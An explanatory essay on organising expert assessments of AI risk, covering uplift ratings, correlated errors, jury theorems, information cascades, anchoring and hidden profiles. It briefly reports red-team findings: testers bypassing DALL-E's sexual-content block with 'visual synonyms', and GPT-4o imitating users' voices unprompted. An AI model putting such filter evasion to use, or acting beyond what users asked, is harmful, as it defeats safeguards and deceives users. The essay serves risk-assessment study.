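# Independence of expert assessments of AI systems: judging separately or in a group

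## What does it mean for expert assessments of an AI system to be independent?

Before selling a powerful AI system, a developer usually asks specialists how dangerous it is. Virologists test whether a chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon, security researchers try to trick it into writing attack code, and panels estimate the probability that a criminal group would succeed with its help. Anyone who makes such a judgment is an assessor. No instrument measures the danger directly, so a few assessors can have a lot of influence, and how an organiser arranges their work may change what they conclude.

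Suppose eight experts must judge how much a new model would help an attacker. The organiser can send each of them the material and collect private scores, or can bring all eight together to discuss it. Private scores record what each expert noticed alone, including mistakes, some of which cancel out in the average. In a discussion, the one expert who knows that a step in the attack cannot work can tell the other seven, but an expert who is wrong about that step may also convince them.

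Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a study from the American research organisation RAND, had experts judge both separately and in a group. Teams of researchers played attackers and wrote plans for a biological attack, and eight adjudicators scored the plans. The adjudicators first scored privately, then met for two days, then scored again, and the study's conclusions were based on the final scores. Four of the adjudicators were experts in biology and four in security, and each scored only the side of a plan that matched their expertise, so only four people judged each side.

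The RAND exercise was an instance of red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make an AI system fail or do harm in order to learn its weaknesses. It aimed to measure uplift, which is how much access to an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task. Mouton and colleagues compared plans from teams that had a language model and the internet with plans from teams that had only the internet. The plans from teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower on a nine-point scale, a difference well within what chance could produce (the models dated from summer 2023). The adjudicators took part in an elicitation, a planned procedure for getting judgments from experts. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes such procedures as often costly and slow. AI researchers also use "eliciting" in a different sense, to mean drawing out a model's full abilities.

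### Finding, rating and estimating

Experts who assess an AI system may be doing any of three jobs, and an arrangement that suits one may spoil another.

One job of expert assessors is to find failures. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives examples from the company's outside testers. Testers of the voice model GPT-4o found that it would sometimes imitate the user's voice without being asked. Testers of the image generator DALL-E got past its block on sexual content with "visual synonyms", words for permitted things that look like forbidden ones. This work produces a list of flaws, and a flaw found by only one of eight testers counts as much as one found by all eight. If all eight try the same trick, they add only one flaw to the list.

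When assessors rate something, they score what is already in front of them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, asks its red teamers to rate uplift from 0 to 4. A 0 means nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search, a 2 means that the model saves an expert meaningful time, and a 4 means rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. In September 2026, two chemistry experts gave Claude Mythos 5.1 a 3, meaning that it was comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it a 0. The average is 2, a score that none of them gave. Each expert rated a scenario that he or she had worked out with the model, so the gap may reflect differences between the sessions as well as between the experts' standards.

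The remaining job is estimating probabilities. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues ask experts questions of this form: if a certain task is the hardest coding task that a model can solve, how likely is it that a cybercrime group with full access to the model could develop a certain type of malware? Experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies between those two. A single ransomware scenario requires 50 such sets of estimates per expert, according to the companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), because it has ten risk factors and experts consider each at five levels of model ability.

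Ratings are easy to confuse with probabilities. An uplift score of 2 is a comparison of the model with a human helper, not an estimate of how many attacks will happen, so panel members could agree on the score and still differ tenfold on the chance of an attack. Red teaming and rating also overlap in practice, as when Anthropic's experts first build a scenario with the model and then score it. But errors affect the two tasks differently. When two red teamers overlook the same flaw, it stays in the product, whereas when two raters err in opposite directions, their average is still roughly right.

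### Procedural, statistical and institutional independence

In writing on AI policy, "independent" usually means that the assessor does not rely on the developer for pay, future work or permission to publish. This institutional independence is scarce. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points to research on early audits, which found that many "external" assessments were hybrids in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope and in some cases could veto publication of bad results. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that evaluators may soften their findings if they hope for another contract or become close to the developer's staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes remedies already used in finance, including public registers of conflicts of interest and a cooling-off period before an auditor can take a job at a company it audited.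 In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access inside their laboratories, but according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), tensions over the right to publish have already put the independence of that work in doubt.

Procedural independence, a narrower idea, holds when every assessor records a judgment before seeing or hearing anyone else's. A judgment made this way is called a separate judgment. An organiser can arrange this condition and check whether it held using a log of who submitted what and when.

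Statistical independence concerns the errors. Write the true value as θ and the judgment of expert *i* as

x_i = θ + e_i

where e_i is that expert's error. The judgments are statistically independent, in the sense that matters here, if the errors are unrelated once the truth is fixed. The condition "once the truth is fixed" does real work. Two good experts will tend to give similar answers because both are tracking the same fact, and that similarity is harmless. Imagine instead someone who already knows θ and learns that the first expert has overshot. If this is a reason to expect that the second has overshot too, the errors are correlated, and the second expert adds less than a count of heads would suggest. (Statisticians would call a constant lean that everybody shares a bias, and keep "correlation" for errors that vary together from item to item. A panel that judges a single model once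 cannot tell the two apart, and averaging removes neither.)

Researchers can't establish statistical independence from a log of submissions. To measure it, they need a good number of items with known answers, which hardly anyone has for AI risk.

An assessment can easily have one of the three properties without the others. Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview says that several evaluators "independently converged" on the view that the model helps most where the user knows least. One expert suggested that the model may only look most helpful there, because people are bad at spotting errors outside their own field. If that is right, the evaluators could have worked separately and still all made the same mistake. Shared errors can also arise when evaluators test the same version of a model. Red teamers of Mythos 5.1 generally used an earlier version with its safeguards removed,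 and Anthropic suspects that some of the model's weaknesses were more pronounced in that version. Any resulting distortion would affect the scores of everyone who used it.

Discussion can also make experts' errors less alike. Suppose all eight experts misread the scenario and assume that the attackers already have the pathogen. Their private scores are procedurally independent, but every score is too high. When they meet, one of them rereads the brief aloud, and everyone corrects their score. The final scores are no longer separate judgments, but the shared error is gone, and the remaining errors may differ from expert to expert.

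Experts can influence each other's judgments even when they are institutionally independent, and experts who lack that independence can still make unrelated errors. Eight tenured professors with no tie to any AI company can all adopt the first figure named in their discussion. Eight of the developer's own employees can score twenty laboratory steps without seeing each other's scores, each making mistakes that come from gaps in their own training. Employment and contracts matter when they push everyone the same way. If all eight assessors would like to be hired again, they may all lean towards a reassuring score, even when they work separately. Apart from that shared incentive, whether experts should judge alone or in a group is a question about the procedural and statistical senses of independence. It depends on whether keeping experts apart makes their errors unrelated and whether it gives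 a better answer.

Most formal procedures deliberately give up procedural independence partway through. In the Delphi method, experts make private estimates over several rounds and receive feedback, usually anonymous, on what the others said and why. In the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), experts make private estimates, discuss them and revise them privately, and the organiser averages the revised estimates. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, strongly recommended Delphi to companies that aim to build AI as capable as people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Murray and colleagues use IDEA.

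The labels that studies use do not reliably show how the judgments were made. Mouton and colleagues called their procedure a Delphi method, although the adjudicators met in person and the lowest and highest scorers explained their scores aloud, which is closer to IDEA. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which uses language models in place of experts, describes the estimates in each round as independent. But from the second round on, every panellist has received a summary of the previous answers, so only the first-round judgments are separate.

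### Agreement and accuracy

Experts who exchange views often end up closer together. This narrowing is called convergence, and it does not by itself show that their judgments have become more accurate. Suppose the right answer is 2, and eight experts privately give uplift scores of 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4. The scores vary widely, but their average is exactly right. If the experts then meet and all settle on 3, they agree perfectly but are off by a full point. Another panel, whose scores average 3, might meet and agree on the correct score of 2. An outsider who doesn't know the right answer, and sees only that scattered scores became unanimous, cannot tell whether a meeting made the panel more or less accurate.

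Studies of AI risk often report agreement because it is what they can measure. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) ran a three-round Delphi with 272 experts between September and November 2025. Participants saw the distribution of the group's answers and the anonymized reasons for them, and could then revise their own. For ratings of vulnerability and responsibility, the study declared consensus when at least 90% of responses lay within one point of the median and more than 60% lay on the median. On a five-point scale, "within one point" can cover three of the five options, so the second condition is stricter. Neither condition tests whether the median is correct. That is reasonable for a study of what experts think deserves priority, but it would be a mistake to cite the same consensus as evidence of how large a risk is.

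Accuracy is the better target, but for the gravest risks there is almost no data to check assessments against. Mouton and colleagues cite a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over about fifty years, of which 36 involved a biological weapon, with a median death toll of zero. Murray and colleagues likewise find too little data on harm from AI to validate their models properly. They mention biological weapons as a partial exception, since the lack of recent attacks at least sets an upper limit on the risk.

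A ceiling on the risk does not show which of two careful estimates is more accurate. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack at 1% and another puts it at 3%. The first gives a year without an attack a probability of 0.99, and the second gives it 0.97. Each such year therefore favours the lower estimate by a factor of 0.99/0.97, or about 1.02, and it would take about 147 of them in a row to favour it by twenty to one. Even this assumes that the risk stays constant, while developers replace their models every few months. The estimates can also affect the outcome. If a high estimate persuades the developer to add safeguards and no attack follows, the estimate may have been wrong, or it may have been right and the safeguards prevented an attack.

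The three jobs differ in how hard their assessments are to check. A failure that a red teamer has found is fairly easy to confirm, because someone else can run the same input again, but nobody can count the failures that everyone missed. A rating of an attack plan can't be tested this way, because no responsible researcher will carry out the plan to see whether it works. Estimated probabilities of rare disasters are even harder to check.

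Researchers can still check expert estimates in part. Murray and colleagues gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review, three of which they had falsified along with the supporting reasons, and the expert objected to all three. Murray and colleagues took this as a sign that the review process works as planned, at least for cybersecurity. The result gives some reassurance that an attentive reviewer catches planted errors, but the test involved only one person and did not show how accurate the other nine probabilities were. Another approach is to rely on superforecasters, who have done exceptionally well on questions whose answers later became known. Their past accuracy might be a reason to trust their estimates on questions whose answers will never be known. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* doubted that this accuracy carries over to such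 technical and novel material. They considered it an open question whether superforecasters can usefully estimate the uplift that a model gives to one specific step of a cyberattack.

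## How much does another expert add when experts share the same errors?

Averaging private scores works best when the experts' errors are unrelated. If the errors tend to fall on the same side of the truth, a large panel may be hardly more accurate than two experts.

### The variance of an average

Take the earlier notation, x_i = θ + e_i, and suppose that no expert leans systematically high or low. Suppose also that every expert's error has the same variance s², and that the errors of any two experts have the same correlation r. The average of n judgments misses the truth by the average of the n errors. The variance of the sum of those errors has n terms equal to s², one for each expert, and n(n−1) terms equal to rs², one for each ordered pair of experts. Dividing by n² gives

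variance of the average = s²(1/n + r(n−1)/n)

The first term shrinks towards zero as the panel grows. The second climbs towards rs² and stays there, however many experts the organiser recruits.

The same result can be put as a headcount. An average of m fully independent experts has variance s²/m. Setting this equal to the expression above and solving for m gives the effective number of assessors:

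effective number = n / (1 + (n−1)r)

As the number of experts n grows, the effective number of independent experts approaches 1/r, where r is the correlation between their errors. Eight experts with r = 0.5 are equivalent to 8/4.5, or about 1.8, independent ones, and adding more experts can't raise that number above 2. If each expert is typically off by one point, the average of eight independent experts is typically off by 0.35 points, while the average of eight experts with r = 0.5 is typically off by 0.75 points.

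| Actual assessors | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 4.7 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 6.4 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 | 1.25 |

Four assessors whose errors correlate at r = 0.3 give a more reliable average than a thousand whose errors correlate at r = 0.5. In the RAND study, where four adjudicators scored each side of an attack plan, doubling the panel would have added the equivalent of about 1.6 independent assessors if r was 0.1, and less than 0.2 if r was 0.5.

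Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied this problem for information sources in general, with special attention to errors that follow a multivariate normal distribution. They described the upper bounds on precision as "remarkably low". They also found that the value each further source adds for a decision-maker can fall rapidly, and that even an unlimited number of dependent sources can be worth much less than knowing the answer.

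Correlated errors also make a panel look more precise than it is. Analysts often estimate the standard error of an average by dividing the sample variance by n and taking the square root. But errors that move together keep the scores close to each other, which lowers the sample variance. With eight experts, s = 1 and r = 0.5, the sample variance will be about 0.5, and the usual calculation gives a standard error of 0.25, a third of the true value of 0.75.

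A bias that all the experts share adds further error. Scott Page, who studies collective judgment at the University of Michigan, writes the expected squared error of the average of n people's judgments as the square of their shared bias, plus their average variance divided by n, plus (n−1)/n times their average covariance. Only the variance term shrinks toward zero as the group grows. If all eight experts rate one point too high, the expected squared error rises from 0.56 to 1.56, and adding more experts with the same bias won't bring it below 1.

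### How correlated are real experts?

Published correlations between experts are often very high. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) cites values of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. Not all such figures can be put straight into the formula, because many are correlations between the experts' judgments rather than their errors.

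*Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) comes closer to measuring the correlation used in the formula. It covers 40 panels of at least ten experts each. The 698 experts gave probability distributions for 586 quantities whose true values were known or later became known. For each expert and quantity, Cooke found the percentile of the expert's distribution at which the true value fell, then correlated these percentiles between experts. The mean correlation was 0.39. This is only a rough guide because percentiles aren't raw errors, but with r = 0.39 a panel of ten would be equivalent to about 2.2 independent experts, and no panel, however large, could be equivalent to more than 2.6.

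Cooke also gives a reason to distrust the formula for some tasks. It assumes that s² is stable, but in these panels a few estimates were so far off that the average percentage error kept jumping as Cooke added data. One panel's average missed a very small true value by eight orders of magnitude. Averaging the experts' best guesses was barely better than picking one expert at random, and larger panels did not have smaller percentage errors. Cooke's advice is to "look for better experts not bigger crowds". Extreme errors matter less for an uplift score from 0 to 4, where no error can exceed four points, than for an estimate of the damage from a cyberattack, where a single estimate can be wrong by a factor of a thousand and dominate the average.

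### Shared errors without contact

Keeping experts apart prevents an information cascade, in which later assessors follow earlier ones and their own evidence no longer affects the result. But it does not remove errors with a common cause. *Jury Theorems* (2021), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls it a "tempting mistake" to think that votes are statistically independent as long as they don't affect one another. Its examples of common causes include shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and noise or heat in the room.

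Shared training is an obvious cause of shared errors. If virologists all learned from textbooks that treat a laboratory step as very hard, and a new kit has since made it easy, they will all tend to underestimate what an attacker with a chatbot and the kit could do. Shared methods have the same effect, since two analysts who use the same statistical procedure both inherit its faults.

The organiser can introduce other shared errors. Suppose a briefing paper describes the attackers as "trained" but doesn't say in what. Biologists may all picture a biology graduate when the organiser meant someone with military training. Or suppose the question is how much a model *could* help a novice. The experts may all imagine the best session a novice might have, when the organiser wants to know about a typical one. Private scoring fixes neither problem, because the experts all still read the same words.

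Test results are another source of shared error, and probably a large one for AI, because a developer often gives every assessor the same results. If the model performed below its real ability in those tests, everyone who trusts them will underestimate the danger. Recruitment can also add shared errors, because an organiser who asks each expert to suggest the next one will tend to get colleagues who read the same papers and already share a view of the risk.

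Broomell and Budescu used a model to study which of these influences matters most. Each expert in the model sees a set of cues, such as medical tests or stock prices, gives each cue a weight, and adds up the weighted cues with some random error. Two experts can agree because they weight the cues alike, or because the cues are correlated, so that different weights give similar answers. Over most of the range they examined, the correlation between cues had a larger effect than the similarity of the weights.

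They tested the model on 16 fantasy-baseball players, who each judged the value of real but unnamed professionals from a few statistics. Each group saw different statistics. The model correctly predicted which groups would agree most and least. Agreement was highest where the statistics had an average correlation of 0.74 and lowest where it was 0.27. The experiment was small, and it measured agreement between judgments, not shared error. Still, it suggests that recruiting people who reason differently may achieve little if they all work from the same few closely related test results. An organiser could give experts different tests to study, but each expert would then be less well informed.

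### Majority votes and Condorcet's theorem

Some panels have to answer yes or no, for instance on whether a model crosses a danger threshold. The classic result for such votes is a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose each voter is right with the same probability p, greater than one half, independently of the others. Then the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. With p = 0.6, the majority is right 65% of the time in a group of three, 73% in a group of nine, and about 98% in a group of 101.

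Shared causes break the independence assumption. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that Condorcet's model requires that nothing between the truth and the votes could affect all the votes. Many expert panels don't meet this requirement because every member has seen the same body of evidence.

Suppose the test results given to a panel are misleading one time in ten. Each expert reaches the right answer with probability 0.7 when the results are sound and 0.3 when they are misleading, and the experts' errors are otherwise independent. A single expert is then right 66% of the time and a majority of nine 82%, but no number of experts can raise the majority's accuracy above 90%. When the results are misleading, a larger panel does worse, with the chance of being right falling from 30% for one expert to 10% for a majority of nine.

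*Jury Theorems* describes a tension between Condorcet's two assumptions, independence and competence. Once the evidence is fixed, the experts' remaining errors may well be independent, but in some cases most experts will be more likely wrong than right. Averaged over all cases, the experts are competent, but their errors are correlated. The article rejects the claim that huge groups become infallible and defends the weaker claim that larger groups tend to be more reliable.

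Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that Condorcet's conclusion about very large groups still holds under some dependence if the average covariance between voters is small enough. For groups of ordinary size, Kaniovski (2008) proved that in one model positive correlation makes a jury less competent, and that adding members can do harm until the jury reaches a certain size. Kaniovski also identified a family of probability distributions for which correlation does not affect the jury's competence. So for yes-or-no votes, knowing p and the correlation between pairs of voters is not always enough to predict how good the majority will be.

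### What disagreement reveals about accuracy

For numerical judgments there is an exact relation between the accuracy of the individuals, their disagreement and the accuracy of their average. Write c for the average of the judgments. Then

(c − θ)² = average of (x_i − θ)² − average of (x_i − c)²

The squared error of the average equals the average squared error minus the variance of the judgments. This follows from splitting each expert's error into (x_i − c) and (c − θ), squaring the sum, and averaging over the experts. The cross term disappears because deviations from an average add up to zero.

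*Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (Krogh and Vedelsby, 1994) derives this identity for groups of neural networks and calls the variance the "ambiguity". *Making the Difference* (Page, 2007) calls the identity the Diversity Prediction Theorem and illustrates it with seven forecasts of the 2005 draft of American football players. The forecasters' average squared error was 137.3. Subtracting the variance of their forecasts, 102.9, gives the squared error of their average forecast, 34.4. The average forecast beat the best single forecaster, whose squared error was 75, but the identity guarantees only that the average is at least as good as a typical forecaster.

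Suppose three experts give scores of 3, 5 and 7, and the truth is 4. Their squared errors are 1, 1 and 9, with an average of 3.67. Their mean score is 5, the variance around it is 2.67, and the squared error of the mean is 3.67 − 2.67 = 1. If the experts then talk and all move to 5, their disagreement disappears and their average squared error falls from 3.67 to 1, but the panel's answer is still 5, which is wrong by one point. Scoring the experts one by one would show a large improvement from discussion, even though a developer who uses only the panel's average would have gained nothing.

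The identity also agrees with the correlation formula. If individual accuracy stays fixed and the experts have no shared bias, the expected variance of the judgments is s²(1−r)(n−1)/n. Subtracting that from s² gives the variance of the average derived earlier. As r rises, the experts disagree less, so less is subtracted from s².

An organiser can also use disagreement to work out a minimum for the experts' error without knowing the truth. Their average squared error must be at least as large as the variance of their judgments, because the squared error of their average can't be negative. For example, three chemistry experts gave Claude Mythos 5.1 uplift scores of 3, 3 and 0, which have a variance of 2. If they had been rating the same scenario, their typical error would have been at least 1.4 points on a scale of 0 to 4, whatever the right answer was. But as Krogh and Vedelsby point out,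 low disagreement does not imply low error.

### Diversity and individual accuracy

Page concludes from the identity that "diversity matters just as much as individual ability". Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, objects that the two terms can't be varied independently. Both depend on the same judgments, so a change that increases disagreement usually changes the individual errors too. If the score of 7 in the example were 13, the variance would rise from 2.67 to 18.67, but the average squared error would rise from 3.67 to 27.67, and the squared error of the mean from 1 to 9. The objection is correct, but a less accurate expert who errs in the other direction can still help. Adding a fourth expert who says 1 to the original three brings the mean to exactly 4, although that expert is as far from the truth as the worst of the others.

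A related dispute concerns a theorem by Lu Hong and Page. They proved that, under certain conditions, a randomly chosen group of problem solvers almost always outperforms a group of the best individual solvers, because the best tend to think alike and get stuck in the same places. According to Page, the problem must be hard, all the solvers must have some skill at it, every imperfect solution must be one that some solver can improve, and the groups must be fairly large and come from a large pool.

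The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticised the theorem as simple and over-interpreted, and others have published rejoinders, largely about the accompanying computer simulations. Romaniega goes further and argues that the assumptions nearly amount to the conclusion. The theorem assumes that solvers never make a solution worse, that someone can always improve it, and that the best individual is imperfect, so the group will win once enough people are added. Romaniega then proves an opposite theorem, in which ability beats diversity once a member of the diverse group can make a single mistake. That theorem has much the same weakness, since it assumes the able group never makes a solution worse. An organiser cannot use either theorem to decide whom to invite. Both also describe people who take turns improving one solution, which is more like red teamers building on each other's attacks than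 raters whose scores are averaged.

Suppose a panel averages the estimates of two experts who each have an error variance of 1, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The average has a variance of 0.9, so the second expert adds very little. If an outsider replaces the second expert, and the outsider's errors have twice the variance but are unrelated to the first expert's, the variance of the average falls to 0.75. The replacement improves the average as long as the outsider's error variance is below 2.6. An outsider can therefore be much less accurate than the expert they replace and still improve the panel, but only if their errors are unrelated to those of the expert who stays. Experts with different job titles may still make related errors, particularly if both read the same briefing paper.

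## How can a discussion lead experts to a shared mistake?

Experts whose private errors are unrelated can still make the same mistake once they hear each other, even without vanity or social pressure. Each expert may reason sensibly about what earlier speakers must have known, but the panel can still fail to use most of its evidence.

### Information cascades

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, imagines 100 people choosing in turn between two unfamiliar restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out thinking that A has a 51% chance of being the better one, and each person also has an equally reliable private tip. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the person whose tip favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person infers what the first person's tip was and sees that it cancels her own, so she relies on the 51% and goes to A as well. She would have chosen A whatever her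 tip, so the third person learns nothing from her choice. Everyone after her is in the same position as she was, so all 100 people eat at A.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) independently reached a similar result in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, and their simplest model fits a panel well. Suppose assessors take turns saying whether an AI model is dangerous, and at the start it is equally likely to be dangerous or not. Each assessor has privately run a test that gives the right answer two times in three. They hear the earlier verdicts but not the test results behind them, and an undecided assessor flips a coin.

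Ana speaks first and reports the result of her test. If Ben's test gave the same result, he repeats her verdict. If it gave the opposite result, the evidence is balanced and he flips a coin.

Suppose Ana and Ben have both said "dangerous", but Chloe's test says "safe". Ana's verdict favours danger by 2 to 1. Ben's is weaker evidence, because he might have used the coin to decide. If the model is dangerous, Ben agrees with Ana with probability 2/3 + (1/3 × 1/2) = 5/6. If it is safe, he agrees with probability 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3. His verdict therefore favours danger by 5 to 4, and the two verdicts together favour it by 2.5 to 1. Chloe's test favours safety by 2 to 1, which reduces the odds on danger to 1.25 to 1, so she says "dangerous".

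She would have said the same if her test had shown danger, so David, who speaks next, learns nothing from her verdict. He faces the same odds of 2.5 to 1 and follows too, as does everyone after him, in what is called an information cascade.

For the first two speakers there are three possible outcomes:

- both give the right verdict: 2/3 × 5/6 = 5/9
- both give the wrong verdict: 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9
- they disagree: 2/9

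If they disagree, their verdicts cancel and the next speaker is in Ana's position. The sequence settles on the right answer with probability (5/9) / (5/9 + 2/9) = 5/7, or about 71%. A single assessor working alone is right 67% of the time, and a majority of nine separate votes is right about 86% of the time. Adding speakers hardly helps, because the chance that no cascade has begun after eight of them is about 1 in 400. By contrast, a majority of 101 separate votes would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

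A cascade also makes the panel look far more certain than it should be. If nine separate tests all pointed to danger, the odds of danger would be 512 to 1. But when nine assessors say "dangerous" in turn, the odds are still 2.5 to 1, because only Ana's and Ben's verdicts carried any information.

The figure of 71% assumes that undecided assessors flip a coin. If they always went with their own test instead, the sequence would settle on the right answer 80% of the time. The yes-or-no format matters even more. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a result by Lee that people generally converge on the right answer when they can choose from a continuous range. If Ben could say "50%" instead of flipping a coin, everyone would know that his test had disagreed with Ana's. A vote on whether a model crosses a danger threshold is therefore more prone to cascades than a round of probability estimates.

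Speaking order also affects how often the panel is right. Suppose Ana, who speaks first, has a test that is very slightly more reliable than the others. Ben and everyone after him then defer to her whatever their own tests show, so the whole panel is right about 67% of the time. If her test is very slightly less reliable, Ben reports his own result, and Chloe's chance of being right rises to about 74%. Bikhchandani and colleagues conclude that it may be better for the best-informed person to speak last, although they doubt that groups would arrange this spontaneously.

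Cascades are also fragile, since they rest on little evidence. Suppose fifty people have said "dangerous" and somebody reads out one more test result, as reliable as the others, that points to safety. The odds that the system is dangerous fall from 2.5:1 to 1.25:1, and the next assessor whose own test points to safety will say "safe".

### How people behave in cascade experiments

In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, Anderson and Holt (1997) tested the model with coloured balls. The experimenters chose one of two urns without showing which. Each participant privately saw one ball drawn from it, heard the earlier guesses, then announced their own guess about the urn, and earned money if it was right. In the version closest to the example above, six people guessed in turn and each ball had a two-in-three chance of indicating the correct urn. Of the 45 sequences in this version, 64%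 produced a cascade that lasted to the end and 27% produced one that broke. People whose own ball contradicted the cascade went against it more than a quarter of the time.

A cascade has little time to break in a sequence of only six guesses. Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues ran sequences of 20 and 40 people in *Self-correcting Information Cascades* (2007). A cascade formed in every sequence, but the first one lasted to the end in only 8 of the 116 forty-person sequences. In 84% of breaks, the person who broke the cascade had drawn a ball that pointed against it, so the break gave later people real information. More than 21% of the wrong cascades that broke were followed by a right one, while fewer than 6% of the right cascades that broke were followed by a wrong one.

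Cascades break partly because people trust their own evidence more than they should. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 experiments and found that the average player went against their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1. A perfectly rational player would do so whenever it was more likely to be wrong than right.

Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment on that paper, objected that Weizsäcker had estimated the signals' reliability from the data, although the experimenters had set it and told the players. Using the true values on a largely overlapping set of 30,683 decisions, they found that people followed others 60% of the time when that was the better choice, not the 44% Weizsäcker had reported. The bias towards one's own signal remained but was smaller, with the tipping point at odds of about 1.6 to 1. Chloe faced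 odds of only 1.25 to 1, so most real participants in her place would probably have announced what their own test showed, a small mistake that would have helped everyone after her.

Most of these participants were students, but there is some evidence on professionals. In *Information Cascades*, Alevy, Haigh and List (2006) ran a similar experiment with traders from the Chicago Board of Trade, who were better than students at judging how much other people's choices revealed. In *Do we follow others when we should outside the lab?*, Stone and Zafar studied a weekly poll in which more than 60 sports journalists rank American college football teams. The journalists could see the panel's combined ranking before updating their own. They learned something from it, but seem to have given it too little weight.

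The pure model exaggerates how readily people abandon their own evidence. But people also count the same evidence twice, which pushes them toward following others. *Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker in which four people at a time made a choice after seeing what earlier groups had chosen. Those earlier choices were partly copies of still earlier ones, so participants should have given them less weight. They rarely did, and on average they would have done better to ignore the earlier choices altogether. In a panel, when three experts repeat something they heard from a fourth, listeners may count it as four independent opinions.

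Incentives to agree may add to the problem. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, tested a rule that rewarded people for conforming to others' reports, and observed substantial cascades. Assessors who think the organiser prefers a harmonious panel may feel a similar incentive, even if nobody pays them to agree.

### Anchoring and status

On many panels, members can speak in any order, interrupt, ask questions and change their minds. They can still make the same mistake, sometimes because the first number anyone mentions influences their judgments.

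Anchoring is the tendency for an estimate to stay close to a number the person has recently considered, even an irrelevant one. In an experiment Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1974, people watched a rigged wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Expertise gives only partial protection against anchoring. In 1987, Northcraft and Neale had estate agents visit a real house and gave them information packs with different asking prices. The agents who saw a higher price valued the house more highly.

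The first score announced in a panel is usually more informative than a random number, because it comes from someone who knows the subject, but it can still make the panel's average much less precise. Suppose eight experts have equally large, unrelated errors. The first announces a score, and the other seven each move halfway towards it. The panel's average is then only as precise as that of about 2.9 independent experts. The range of scores has also halved, so the panel looks more reliable than before.

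Status can give one person's view the same influence, even if that person speaks late. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Torrance gave American bomber crews, each made up of a pilot, a navigator and a gunner, puzzles that included one about the profit from buying and selling a horse twice. When one crew member had the right answer, the crew was most likely to adopt it if he was the pilot and least likely if he was the gunner, although knowing how to fly a bomber doesn't help solve the horse puzzle.

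Experts assessing an AI system can reach a shared mistake by deferring to a prominent colleague on a question outside that colleague's expertise, and this can be hard to notice. For example, a famous virologist deserves deference on whether a laboratory step works, but a junior colleague who teaches undergraduates may know more about how often a novice would misread a chatbot's instructions for that step. If the panel defers to the virologist on both questions, it loses the better evidence on the second.

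### Discussion of what everyone already knows

Discussion ought to be most useful when each expert has evidence that the others lack. Suppose four assessors all know the same four reassuring facts about a model, and each also knows two worrying facts that nobody else knows. Each has more reassuring facts than worrying ones and concludes that the model is safe. Together, though, they know eight worrying facts and only four reassuring ones. If all the facts matter equally, separate votes would produce a unanimous wrong answer, and only an exchange of facts could correct it. Psychologists call this situation a hidden profile.

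Facts that everyone knows are more likely to come up in a discussion than facts that only one person knows. If each assessor mentions each fact they know with probability 0.3, a fact that all four know comes up with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or 0.76, while a fact that only one knows comes up with probability 0.3. On average, the panel will hear roughly three of the four reassuring facts, which everyone knows, but only 2.4 of the eight worrying ones, which are each known to one person. The conversation will therefore sound reassuring even if everyone is candid.

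Garold Stasser and William Titus showed the effect in 1985. Groups of four students chose among three imaginary candidates for student body president, one of whom was clearly the best given all the information. When every member had read everything, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. When the experimenters split that candidate's good points among the members, only 18% of groups did. The students were free to share what they knew, but discussion mostly failed to bring the missing facts together.

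The finding held up well in a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod of 65 hidden-profile studies with 3,189 groups. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had full information, and they talked about shared facts far more than unshared ones. Groups that mentioned a larger proportion of their unshared facts made better decisions.

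These experiments arrange the facts so that everyone starts out wrong. Nobody knows how often AI panels face such a problem, and when the shared facts support the right answer, dwelling on them does little harm. But the conditions are plausible, since everyone receives the developer's test report, while perhaps only the person who ran a given session saw the model correct a user's mistake halfway through a procedure.

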